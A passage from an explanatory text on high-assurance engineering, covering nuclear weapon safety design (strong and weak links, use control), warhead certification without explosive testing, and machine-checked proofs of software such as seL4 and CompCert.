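Testing could not show that a weapon met the one-in-a-million limit, because that would take about three million staged accidents without a detonation. Wolfgang's lower estimate is tens or hundreds of thousands of test parts, which is still far more than the United States would ever build for its weapons. Donnell concludes that it is "impossible to test-in safety". Staged accidents also destroy the weapon and cost too much, and for some accidents no suitable test site exists.

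Even with unlimited money, the testers would not know which accidents to stage. A failure rate depends on how often each kind of accident happens, and nobody can list all the kinds. In 2008, a maintenance crew at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming entered a missile silo to check a faulty sensor and found there had been a fire five days earlier. A battery charger had leaked hydrogen into stale air, near a flammable shotgun case full of ammunition and near cables wrapped in duct tape. The warhead was undamaged, but a safety engineer could hardly have put that combination on a list of test conditions. Donnell therefore advises designers to assume that fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity may all occur in one accident, in the worst possible order. Cryptographers make a similar assumption about attackers, although these accidents involve no attacker.

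### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

The engineers at Sandia wanted a weapon whose safety would not depend on which accident happened. Their approach, called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety (ENDS), requires the weapon to keep dangerous energy away from its critical parts until the weapon is permanently unable to work. They based it on four principles, which the government has published in general terms.

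Designers apply the principle of isolation by enclosing the parts needed for a detonation in a metal barrier that blocks electricity, including lightning. The barrier needs gateways to let in the firing signal when the President has authorised it. These gateways are called strong links, and they are rugged switches that should stay in the safe position through a crash or the early part of a fire.

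Incompatibility means that a strong link responds only to a signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. The old ready/safe switch failed this requirement because 28 volts could operate it, and aircraft are full of 28-volt wires. Wolfgang says designers also avoid 440-volt three-phase current, a common commercial supply. A strong link instead needs a "unique signal", a complex pattern of long and short electrical pulses. If it receives any other pattern, it locks in the safe position. Weapons typically have two strong links with different patterns. A person has to enter the first pattern, which the weapon does not store. The second usually comes from a sensor once it recognises the expected flight path. The fall at Goldsboro resembled a deliberate drop, but a fall can't produce a pattern that a crew member has to enter.

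No barrier can survive every fire, so designers also use inoperability. They include a weak link, a part the weapon needs to detonate, and make sure it fails early and permanently. It might contain a material that melts well before the strong links do. Wolfgang compares the weak link to an ice-cream bar and the strong link to a steel combination lock in the same fire. The ice cream melts before the lock is soft enough to open by mistake, just as the weak link's failure disables the weapon before the strong link fails.

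Suppose that a weak link fails at 200°C and the strong links are dependable up to 600°C (these figures are invented). If they heat up together, the engineer only has to show that the weak link fails first, regardless of what started the fire, how hot it gets or how long it burns. The order could be reversed if a jet of flame heated the strong links while the weak link stayed cool, so designers try to put the parts close together. The weak link must also survive normal conditions, which for some weapons include temperatures of up to about 68°C. If it failed too easily, the weapon might not work when the President ordered its use.

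This approach partly resembles a cryptographic reduction. The engineers can't examine every possible accident, so they argue that a firing signal can get through only if something imitates the unique signals, or if the barrier or strong links fail before the weak link does. Each of these possibilities is specific enough to investigate. The argument is less complete than a reduction, which covers even unforeseen attacks, because the engineers have to find every route by which energy could reach the detonators. They do this with fault trees, diagrams that work backwards from a detonation to the failures that could cause it, and they may miss a route.

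### Independence and shared causes of failure

The fourth principle, independence, makes the very small probabilities easier to reach. Engineers can't test a switch enough to show that it fails in only one accident in a million. But about 3,000 clean trials would support a claim of one in a thousand, and if two such devices fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same accident is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

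In Wolfgang's simplified warhead, an ordinary safety switch and two strong links protect the weapon in storage. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. In an accident, the engineer assumes that the damage has bypassed the ordinary switch and counts only the strong links, which gives one in a million. Both figures match the Walske limits.

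The multiplication is valid only if nothing makes the devices fail together. Suppose that in one accident in 100,000 a single cause, such as a faulty batch of springs in both strong links, defeats both at once. The total probability is then about

1/1,000,000 + 1/100,000 = 11/1,000,000,

or about 1 in 91,000, which is eleven times the limit. Improving the strong links would hardly help. If each failed independently in only one accident in 10,000, the total would still be slightly more than 1 in 100,000, because nearly all the risk would come from the shared cause.

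Engineers would also have trouble finding such a cause by testing each strong link separately, because it raises each link's failure rate only from 1 in 1,000 to 1.01 in 1,000. To meet the limit, they must be confident that shared causes occur in fewer than one in a million accidents, which is as hard to test as the original claim. So they have to rely on knowing how the devices work. If the two strong links use different mechanisms and signals, engineers can argue that few causes would affect both.

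Knight and Leveson's separately written programs had the same weakness. In a chapter of *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015), Elise Rowan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, warns that some connections between a weapon's parts may appear only when the weapon is severely damaged. The parts could seem independent in every ordinary test and still fail together in a crash. Weaver adds that independence becomes harder to achieve as weapons become more complex.

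### What tests and models still have to show

With ENDS, engineers still need tests to show that a strong link stays shut under impact, that a weak link melts when it should, and that no common electrical signal resembles the unique signals. For weak links, they prefer to rely on simple physical properties such as a melting point, which they can measure accurately and which will be the same in any fire.

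Engineers mostly use computer models of how heat, force and electricity spread through a whole weapon to find out which part will fail first. They check the models against physical tests of parts and sometimes of complete assemblies. The tests also cover some complicated accidents that the models can't represent well. Because engineers rely mainly on the models, an error in a model of heat flow could lead them to think that the weak link always fails first when in some fires it does not.

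The argument also holds only if the factory built the weapon as designed. Testing whether a strong link will survive a fire often destroys the link. Sandia therefore closely controls the materials and manufacturing of such parts, and tests samples from the stockpile as the weapons age.

Reviewers inside and outside the design team challenge the argument for each weapon. Donnell writes that only the designers have to prove the design safe, while everyone else tries to find fault with their proof. He concedes that some parts of a design "can never live up to the perfection" that the term "assured safety" suggests. In its manual, the Department of Defense likewise promises "acceptable assurance" rather than absolute assurance.

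### Deliberate misuse

Walske's numbers cover malfunctions and accidents in a weapon that has received no arming signal, so they do not account for a person who sends the right one. A lightning strike or burning cable is extremely unlikely to produce a strong link's pattern, but someone who has learned the pattern can enter it. The electronic door lock with the forgotten secret number had the same flaw.

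Sandia's engineers already treated deliberate misuse as a separate problem in 1961. They listed four kinds of hazard: spontaneous malfunctions, malfunctions caused by the surroundings, human mistakes, and deliberate unauthorised acts. They warned that seals and safety wires, which help prevent mistakes, might do less against someone who wanted the weapon to explode. They recommended switches inside the weapon that would operate only on receiving a code sent from elsewhere.

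The military calls such protection use control. Many weapons now have a permissive action link, which prevents arming until someone enters a code. Some have a system that lets their guards disable them, or one that detects tampering and automatically destroys critical parts. The Department of Defense also screens the people who work with weapons and enforces a two-person rule. Nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. To test the guards, the department stages mock attacks, similar to the penetration tests that companies run on their computers.

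The published requirements for these protections are mostly qualitative. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) contains four standards. Two require measures to prevent nuclear yield in an accident and to prevent accidental arming or launch. The other two concern deliberate acts and require measures to prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without orders, and to prevent unauthorised access or actions "by physical or digital means". None of the four contains a probability. The department also has Walske's numbers for accidents, but it has published no equivalent for deliberate acts.

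The words about digital means were new in 2024, and they take effect only when the department has revised its more detailed rules. In July 2026, *DoW Issuances*, an official list from the Department of War, as the department is now called, still included the 2021 version of the older manual. The fourth standard in that version requires only "adequate security".

The Department of Energy makes a similar distinction in its August order, which also covers work on weapons at its own sites. For each credible sequence of events that could lead to an unintended detonation, the order requires at least two independent safeguards. To prevent malevolent acts, it requires "positive measures", which can be any design feature, rule or procedure that helps. The department adds that "prevent" implies an absolute assurance that nobody can guarantee.

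A classified attachment to the order does set numerical requirements for use control, but these are for how long the equipment must delay someone trying to use a weapon without permission. Cryptographers similarly measure security by how much work an attacker would have to do. Outsiders can't judge whether the required delays are long enough.

It would be hard to set a probability for deliberate misuse. Rowan reports in Ahn and colleagues' collection that in 2011 the American National Academies advised the government not to rely on probability calculations to improve security at its nuclear weapon sites, because nobody could give sound probabilities for the possible attacks. The probabilities would also change as attackers learned more. Studying a weak link's design doesn't change the temperature at which it melts, but studying a code lock may give an attacker a much better chance of opening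 it.

The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) requires repeated reviews of new threats. Contractors must also look for malicious parts from suppliers and assess whether anyone has tampered with a weapon's design or software. The Department of Defense tries to keep dangerous knowledge away from people who could use it, so its 2024 rules bar people from serving on a two-person team with access to a weapon if they are cleared for Sigma 14, a category of secrets that covers ways of getting around use control.

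Adversaries can also attack the "always" half of the rule. In 1961 Sandia's engineers warned that if headquarters could lock weapons from a distance, an enemy might find a way to do the same and disable much of the American arsenal. The Department of Energy now calls this "denial of authorized use" and requires protection against it. Each added code or lock can create the same conflict as the switches did, because it may keep out a thief but also give a saboteur a way to disable the weapon.

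### The critics and the laboratories' reply

The government was slow to put ENDS into its weapons. Refitting old ones was expensive, and the military already thought them safe enough, so engineers mostly added ENDS when they designed or modernised a weapon. In 1990, about twenty years after Sandia had developed it, a panel chaired by the physicist Sidney Drell told Congress that only about half of the stockpile had it. The other half still relied on older protections, which the burned circuit boards had shown could fail unpredictably.

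The journalist Eric Schlosser, who obtained Parker Jones's memo through a freedom of information request, described this delay in *Command and Control* (2013). His book centres on a 1980 accident in Damascus, Arkansas, in which a repairman dropped a heavy socket into a missile silo, puncturing a fuel tank. Hours later the missile exploded, killing one man and throwing the warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate. Schlosser's subtitle refers to "the illusion of safety". Rowan notes that two former defence secretaries, Robert McNamara and William Perry, also thought luck had helped avoid a nuclear catastrophe.

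The political scientist Scott Sagan made a broader criticism in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He doubted that careful design, backup safeguards and strict procedures could reliably prevent accidents in organisations as complicated as those that run nuclear forces. Some of his examples come from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Air Force went ahead with a scheduled missile test in California, radar operators received false warnings of missiles from Cuba, and an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace. Any of these could have led one side to think that the other was attacking. Strong links and weak links would not have prevented a launch ordered by mistake, because the President's order would have been valid and the crews would have entered the correct signals.

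The laboratories reply that the weapons themselves are now much safer. Their safety features are passive, so they work without power or human action, and they protect against accidents nobody predicted. The Department of Defense stated in its 2020 handbook that all American warheads meet the Walske criteria, although some lack optional features such as explosives that are harder to set off by accident. These explosives are heavier and bulkier, so they don't fit in every weapon. Some outside experts are also fairly confident. Weaver cites a 2012 workshop held by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of nuclear policy, and another scientific organisation. One participant said that safety "is not something I lose sleep over", and the participants worried more about costs, security and command than about accidental detonation.

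Most of the calculations and test results are classified, so the public has to take much of this on trust. The published principles explain why a modern weapon should be safer than the Goldsboro bomb, but they do not show whether the strong links in a particular warhead are independent enough to justify the one-in-a-million figure. Weaver, who worked on weapon safety at Sandia, points out that most engineers in the 1950s and 1960s also believed their designs were safe, and that later accidents or experiments may expose mistakes in the current ones. The laboratories can also lose knowledge. They designed no new weapons between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s, and when engineers then began to modernise the W76 warhead, they had to work out why their predecessors had made many of the design choices.

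## Certifying warheads without explosive tests

Strong links and weak links serve the "never" half of the always/never rule. The "always" half requires a warhead to explode with close to its full force even after decades in storage. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon by exploding it since 23 September 1992, but its laboratories still judge every year whether the warheads would work.

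The United States stopped testing because the Cold War had ended and many members of Congress wanted a worldwide ban, not because engineers had found something better. According to GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, the country began a moratorium on its own in 1992, and the Department of Energy developed the Stockpile Stewardship Program to compensate for the lack of tests. The United States later signed a 1996 treaty against all nuclear explosions but never ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists it among nine countries that must still ratify the treaty before it can take effect.

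### The evidence the laboratories use instead

Most modern warheads explode in two stages. In the first, called the primary, high explosive crushes a hollow plutonium shell (the pit) until a chain reaction starts, and a small amount of hydrogen gas strengthens the reaction. Energy from the primary then ignites the second stage, which produces most of the explosion. If the primary is too weak, the second stage may not ignite, so physicists pay particular attention to how much energy the primary will release.

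The only measurements of complete American warheads exploding come from the tests before the moratorium. The United States carried out 1,030 tests, about half of all nuclear tests ever conducted, according to *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, an article from the Russian state agency TASS.

The laboratories also examine the weapons themselves. Each year technicians take a few of each type out of the stockpile, dismantle them and test the parts. For many years the usual sample was eleven of each type. If a tenth of the weapons of one type had the same detectable defect, technicians testing 22 weapons over two years would miss it with a probability of 0.9²², or about 10 percent. If only one in a hundred had it, they would miss it about 80 percent of the time.

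Military crews flight-test missiles and bombs without live nuclear warheads. On 17 November 2026 the Air Force launched an unarmed Minuteman III missile from California, one of more than 300 such launches, according to The Vanguard USA's *Air Force Test-Launches Unarmed Minuteman III ICBM* (2026). Three hundred successes in a row would put the missile's failure rate below about 1 percent, but would not test the nuclear explosion.

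To study nuclear explosions without causing one, scientists in tunnels under the Nevada desert use high explosive to crush plutonium in arrangements that can't sustain a chain reaction. These subcritical experiments show how the metal behaves under extreme pressure. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, looks after the warheads. Its head, Brandon Williams, told senators in May 2026 that the agency conducts more than a thousand non-explosive tests a year, according to TASS.

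Each of these tests covers only part of a warhead or part of its operation. Physicists combine the results in computer simulations of the whole explosion and check the simulations against instrument recordings from before 1992.

Finally, people have to judge the evidence. According to the National Academies, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, which design the nuclear parts, and the director of Sandia each write to the Secretary of Energy every year. Each director assesses whether the stockpile is safe, reliable and effective, and gives an opinion on whether nuclear testing needs to resume in the following year. Because the directors write separately, one who has doubts can report them without the others' agreement.

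None of this gives the laboratories a measured failure rate for the nuclear parts, but explosive tests did not either. Raboin (2013), in *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship*, a guide for new staff at Livermore, explains that there were too few tests to measure one even before the ban. Ten successes in ten explosions would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that a design's failure rate was below about 26 percent. When the laboratories report a weapon's overall reliability to the military, they count the nuclear parts as perfectly reliable (1.0).

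Designers used explosive tests to learn how a warhead behaved. When a test failed, they found out what to avoid and gave the next version more room for error. They rarely measured exactly how much room it had.

### How engineers calculate margin and uncertainty

In about 2000, the laboratories began to put numbers on this room for error, when they had to certify changes meant to extend the life of a warhead called the W87. The method is called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU), and NNSA later adopted it as its principal way of assessing warheads. It has five steps:

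1. The engineer chooses one way the warhead could fail and a quantity that determines whether it does. If the failure is that the second stage doesn't ignite, the quantity could be the energy the primary releases.
2. He estimates the threshold, which is the value at which the warhead would just fail.
3. He estimates the value the real warhead will reach. The margin, M, is the distance between this value and the threshold. Both estimates assume the worst conditions the warhead is supposed to withstand on its way from storage to the target, however unlikely those conditions are.
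4. He estimates how far each figure could be wrong, and combines the two into a total uncertainty, U.
5. He divides M by U. If the result is well above 1, the warhead should work even if the estimates are somewhat wrong.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the second stage needs 6 units of energy, with an uncertainty of 0.6, and the primary should release 9 units, with an uncertainty of 0.8. Each uncertainty is one standard deviation, a common measure of how far a value typically strays from its average. The margin is 9 − 6 = 3. If the two errors are independent, the total uncertainty is

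U = √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1,

so M/U is 3. Raboin treats a ratio above 3 as high confidence and one below 2 as a reason for closer study. If ageing reduced the expected release to 8 units, the ratio would fall to 2. The laboratory might then restore the margin, for example by replacing the hydrogen gas more often.

If both errors follow a bell curve, a ratio of 3 means the primary has about a 1 in 740 chance of being too weak, and a ratio of 2 means about 1 in 44. Much of U comes from gaps in physicists' knowledge, which affect every warhead of the same type. If physicists have underestimated the energy the second stage needs, they have done so for all of them. In the worst case, 1 in 740 is therefore the chance that the whole type would fail, rather than the fraction of warheads that would fail.

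Engineers reasoned this way before nuclear weapons existed. In 1939 Alfred Pugsley published a similar calculation for aircraft, whose strength and loads both vary. Raboin notes that designers of bridges and spacecraft use related methods. QMU therefore has more in common with ordinary engineering than with cryptography. A cryptographer can count a cipher's unbroken rounds, which gives a margin, but has no comparable way to estimate the uncertainty in that margin.

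Warhead designers can't measure the threshold directly, the way bridge builders can load a sample beam until it breaks. To measure it for the primary, they would have to explode a series of weaker and weaker warheads. Without such tests, they have to rely largely on simulations and old records to estimate it.

### What outside reviewers endorsed and criticised

JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, reviewed QMU in the summer of 2004, when the laboratories had only begun to develop it. Congress then requested another review from the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies. *Evaluation of QMU Methodology*, the council's 2009 report, called QMU "sound and valuable" and recommended that the laboratories use it more.

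The reviewers also found serious gaps. The laboratories had not finished identifying the "performance gates", the points during an explosion at which a warhead must perform well enough for the next stage to work. They needed better ways to find uncertainties, combine them and calculate how an error at one stage would affect the next. Different laboratories used the same terms differently. The reviewers warned that, because QMU depends heavily on expert judgement, it would work only if the laboratories kept good weapon designers. *Evaluation of QMU Methodology* also cites a senior manager at Sandia who described quantifying uncertainty as a goal the laboratory had not yet reached.

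The most serious errors may come from an uncertainty that nobody has listed. In the invented example, suppose the plutonium has an unknown property that adds an independent uncertainty of 1.2. The true U is then √(1² + 1.2²), or about 1.6, and the ratio is 1.9 instead of 3. The chance of failure is about 1 in 36, but the engineer still believes it is 1 in 740. Raboin includes "unknown-unknowns" among the sources of uncertainty and sensibly advises engineers to add a cautious allowance for them, but they can only guess how large it should be. Longer keys likewise did little to protect SIKE against an attack that nobody had foreseen.

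The reviewers' other main concern was how far a warhead may differ from tested designs. Congress wanted to know whether QMU could make new tests less likely if the government built the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a proposed weapon that it later cancelled. The National Research Council answered that the laboratories could in principle certify a new design without a nuclear test if it was sufficiently "close" to tested ones and they had old test data, simulations and a more mature form of QMU. But the laboratories had no agreed way to measure closeness, so the reviewers asked them to look for one and to justify in detail which old tests supported the new design.

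An old warhead can drift from its tested design too. Over several refurbishments, a factory may replace an adhesive, change a supplier and cast a part by a new process. Each version may differ only slightly from the one before, while the latest differs much more from the warhead that exploded in Nevada. To notice this, engineers have to compare every change with the tested original and consider the changes together.

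JASON has examined ageing in separate reviews, and concluded in 2006 that most types of primary could last more than a century before changes in their plutonium became a problem. In 2009 it found no evidence that ageing and refurbishment had increased the risk to certification. But in 2019 it criticised the laboratories for giving too little priority to research on plutonium ageing over the previous decade, and urged the government to resume making pits as quickly as possible, in case the metal deteriorated sooner than expected.

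### The dispute over resuming tests

On 29 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he had ordered. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) pointed out that the Department of War doesn't test nuclear weapons, while the Department of Energy constantly tests them in many ways without a nuclear explosion. Some people thought the president meant nuclear explosions and others missile flights, and later remarks by his vice president and defence secretary did not settle the question.

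In 2026, the US administration kept open the possibility of explosive tests. In February, the State Department official Christopher Yeaw said that the United States would return to testing, according to *US to Return to Nuclear Tests on Equal Basis, Without Atmospheric Explosions* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He ruled out huge atmospheric explosions like Ivy Mike, the hydrogen bomb test of 1952. In March, his colleague Thomas DiNanno told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like. He did not rule out underground explosions, according to *State Dept* (2026), a Reuters story published by Newsmax.

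On 30 September 2026, NNSA set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests elsewhere (NNSA, 2026). The experiment imitated a "decoupled" test, in which a country explodes a weapon inside a large cavity to weaken the tremors that would reveal it. China is alleged to conduct such tests in secret (Trevithick, 2026, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Russia and China deny carrying out secret nuclear explosions, and some experts question the American accusations. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that none of the official nuclear powers had conducted a nuclear test since the mid-1990s (Kommersant, 2026, *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*). North Korea conducted the last known test in 2017.

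The argument for new American tests has mostly rested on reasons other than doubts about the warheads. DiNanno complained that the alleged Russian and Chinese tests put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage" as long as it did not test. In May 2026 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, told senators that the heads of the laboratories and the military's Strategic Command had again certified the stockpile as reliable. He saw no technical need for an explosive test, but said the president might want one for other reasons. Williams agreed that there was no technical need and called the other reasons geopolitical and political, TASS reported.

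A single successful explosion, counted as a pass or fail result, would show with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate was below 95 percent. Physicists would learn more by comparing measurements from the explosion with their simulations, especially for a warhead unlike those tested before, such as one with a new design or a very old pit. But Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that specialists expected other countries to follow an American test with their own and use the chance to catch up. Because the United States already has records from about half of the world's tests, its rivals may have more to gain from each additional explosion.

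The laboratory directors' confidence also depends on those records. They certify warheads descended from designs their predecessors exploded, using simulations that physicists check against the results of those explosions. A very simple design may need less test data. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without first testing its design in a nuclear explosion. For modern two-stage warheads, it gave up explosive tests only after conducting more than a thousand. This experience supports relying on understanding to extend old test results, but does not show that understanding can replace them.

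## Machine-checked proofs of high-assurance software

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program or design meets a written specification. Programmers can sometimes prove what a program will do for every possible input because the meaning of its code can be defined exactly, whereas warhead designers have to estimate how plutonium behaves under pressure. Most of the proofs below concern the code that runs, but cryptographers' security proofs usually concern a scheme on paper.

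### A small example

Suppose a programmer needs a function that removes the minus sign from a number x. He writes one that returns −x if x is less than 0 and returns x otherwise. His specification is that the result is never negative. The proof has two cases. If x is 0 or more, the function returns x, which is not negative. If x is less than 0, it returns −x, which is positive.

Most readers would accept this proof. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step against fixed rules of logic, would reject the second case if the computer stores x in 32 bits. x can then range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest value has no positive counterpart, and on most processors the function would return it unchanged. A million random tests would probably miss this value, just as they would probably miss the door lock's secret number.

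The programmer can add to the specification the condition that x is never the lowest number. The proof assistant then accepts the proof, which covers all 4,294,967,295 remaining inputs. But any code that calls the function now has to meet the condition, and if that code is unverified, no proof rules out the lowest number as an input.

The specification is also too weak, since a function that always returns 0 would satisfy it. The programmer has to add that the result equals x or −x. The proof assistant can't detect this omission, because it checks the program only against the specification he wrote.

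Spiwack (2026) writes in *Are we formal proofs yet?* that for half a century programmers treated formal proofs as an afterthought at best, and that such proofs have become fashionable only in recent months. Programmers neglected them partly because they take a lot of work.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that has unrestricted control of the hardware. One bug in a kernel can expose every program on the computer. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, estimates that mainstream operating systems, with tens of millions of lines of code, contain thousands of bugs. He and seL4's other designers kept it to about 10,000 lines by leaving most services, such as file systems and device drivers, to ordinary programs that run on top of it.

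Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented in *seL4* what they believed was the first proof that the code of a complete, general-purpose kernel does what its specification requires. They described the kernel at three levels of detail. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, pick any program that is ready to run, or none. A more detailed specification requires it to pick the ready program with the highest priority and to let programs of equal priority take turns. The C code does this with pointers and linked lists. The team proved that the detailed specification allows everything the C code does, and that the abstract specification allows everything the detailed one allows.

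The team proved this by considering one step of the code at a time. They showed that if the code and the specification start in matching states, then for every step the code can take, the specification allows a step after which the states match again. The code therefore never departs from the specification, however long it runs. The proof needed more than 150 invariants, which are statements that hold before and after every request to the kernel. For example, one invariant is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. Most of the work went into proving these invariants.

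Klein and colleagues assumed that a program running on the kernel could change its own data in any way and send the kernel any request, so their proof covers malicious programs as well as faulty ones. If the proof's assumptions hold, no request can crash the kernel, trap it in an endless loop or overflow its memory buffers.

The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and its proof had 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of code. Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues expected the proof of a similar kernel to take about six person-years. They compared this effort with certification under Common Criteria, an international scheme whose highest levels require some formal methods. By an industry rule of thumb, certifying seL4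 at the second-highest level would have cost $87 million.

Verifying changes to the kernel can also take a lot of work. One new feature altered less than 5 percent of the code, but it broke many of the invariants and took about a person-year to verify.

The verification also uncovered 144 bugs in the C code. Student projects and work on a version for Intel processors had already uncovered 16 before the team began verifying the code in earnest. Most of the 144 were simple slips, but many could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. For example, the code checked for 0 to see whether any device needed attention, but the hardware uses 255 to signal that none does. The students were using the kernel rather than testing it systematically, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the 144 a good tester would have found.

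### Later proofs and their limits

A kernel that follows its specification is still insecure if the specification allows something dangerous. Heiser points out that nobody can prove that a specification has all the properties people expect, because those expectations are informal. The team could only choose important properties and prove them one by one. They proved that, in a correctly configured system, a program can't change data without permission (integrity), read it without permission (confidentiality) or take resources that belong to another program (availability).

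They also removed the compiler from what a user has to trust. A compiler translates C into the binary instructions that the processor executes, and it can do so incorrectly. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a further proof that the binary code behaves as the C proof assumes. Heiser reports that the proofs now total well over a million lines.

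Some versions of seL4 have more proofs than others. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists the complete set of proofs for one older 32-bit Arm board. For Intel processors, the seL4 project has proved only that the C code meets its specification. In 2026 the project announced that it had completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm, the type of processor in most phones. All these proofs apply to a kernel that runs on a single processor core, so a manufacturer that runs seL4 on all eight cores of a modern chip is using a version that nobody has fully verified.

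seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. On Arm, the kernel contains about 340 lines of assembly (code written directly as processor instructions), which the proofs assume are correct. The proofs also leave out about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. They assume that the processor works as its makers describe and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. They treat some of the hardware's memory management less rigorously than the rest, and the team acknowledges that it may have missed a necessary condition there.

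seL4 reports that nobody has found a departure from the specification in the verified code since 2009, despite continual testing and more than ten years of deployment. Over the same period, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. This is the project's own count, but the code and proofs are public, and a bug in the verified part would make the name of whoever found it.

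One of the assumptions failed in a verified version of the kernel. In July 2026 seL4 (2026) fixed a bug on 32-bit Arm processors that was present in every earlier release. A program with certain permissions could remove a page of memory from use and then make the kernel tidy the processor's cache, its fast temporary memory, for that page. The kernel didn't check whether the page was still in use, and the resulting error crashed the whole system. The proof that the kernel never crashes had assumed that cache operations do not affect the kernel. Klein and colleagues had written in 2009 that this was true only if the kernel used those operations correctly, and in at least one case it did not. The proof itself contained no mistake. Systems built with the project's two standard frameworks didn't give their components the necessary permissions, so many users were probably not at risk.

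### Spectre and the missing clock

Spectre, an attack disclosed in January 2018, exploits a more basic gap in the model. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and executes them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched stay in the cache. An attacker can cause a wrong prediction that makes a victim's program fetch data from an address that depends on a secret. The attacker then times his own memory accesses to find out the address. Neither program has to break the kernel's memory-access rules.

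*Crisis*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group that built seL4, reports that the kernel was vulnerable to Spectre and answers "an unequivocal yes" to whether one program could attack another on seL4. A related flaw, Meltdown, required a patch that slowed the kernel down.

seL4's confidentiality proof was already several years old, and it remained valid. It shows that secrets cannot leak through the channels in its model, but the model does not include time. The team knew about this gap. In September 2017 two of its members, Qian Ge and Gernot Heiser, had published a paper called *Your Processor Leaks Information – and There's Nothing You Can Do About It*. The attack on SSL's padding had also relied on timing that a proof left out.

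The group has been working on a defence called time protection, which Sison (2026) describes in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*. The kernel gives each program its own part of the large caches. When it switches between programs, it clears the small caches and waits until a fixed time, so that one program's activity no longer affects another's speed. But the Intel and Arm processors that Ge examined had no instructions for clearing some of these. The group, with ETH Zurich, now has an experimental processor with such instructions. The proof is still under way and will apply only to hardware that has them.

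Sison also describes a gap between seL4's specification and what programmers expect from its manual. For example, the manual states what a program can rely on when a request to wait for a signal returns. While the program waits, the kernel may handle any number of requests from other programs. The existing proofs treat each request separately, and nobody has yet proved that together they produce the behaviour described in the manual. Sison expects to finish such proofs soon for a few important requests.

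### Random tests of a verified compiler

seL4's record comes from one project's account of its own work. A controlled comparison of verified and unverified software exists for compilers. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, wrote a program called Csmith that generates random but valid C programs. They had several compilers translate each program and ran the results. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake.

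Over three years, researchers testing compilers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Silent mistranslation is more dangerous because the programmer gets no warning and may have written correct code.

One of the compilers Csmith tested was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. The mistranslations Csmith found came from the front end, the part that reads the C text, which the developers had not yet verified. They later verified more of the compiler. In another case, CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for a PowerPC processor, because the formal model of the processor omitted the limit.

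The middle stages of a compiler rearrange a program to make it faster. Yang and colleagues found errors in these stages in every compiler they tested except CompCert. By early 2011, CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could no longer find a mistranslation, after about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence because the same tests had found errors in every other compiler.

### Bugs in three verified distributed systems

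Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system is a group of computers that work together, for example to keep identical copies of a database even if one of them crashes. Using human reviewers as well as tests, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

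None of the bugs was in the protocols (the rules by which the computers coordinate), which were the main subject of the proofs. Faria's mailing-list post *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) points to a passage in which Fonseca and colleagues wrote that they had spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs. Such protocols are notoriously hard to get right, so this result counts strongly in favour of the proofs.

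The bugs were in the specifications, the supporting tools and the "shim layer", a small amount of unverified code that connects the verified code to the network and the disk. For example, a proof may assume that a saved file is always complete, when a power cut can leave only half of it on the disk. After a restart, the verified code will process the half file exactly as specified and may still lose a customer's data.

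MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, adds that a specification may guarantee too little, and mentions the question of whether a system may carry out the same request twice. If the request is a bank transfer and the specification doesn't forbid repetition, a system that pays twice can still be proved correct. The tools could also fail, and one reported that a proof had succeeded when the program checking it had crashed.

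### Red teams against a drone and a helicopter

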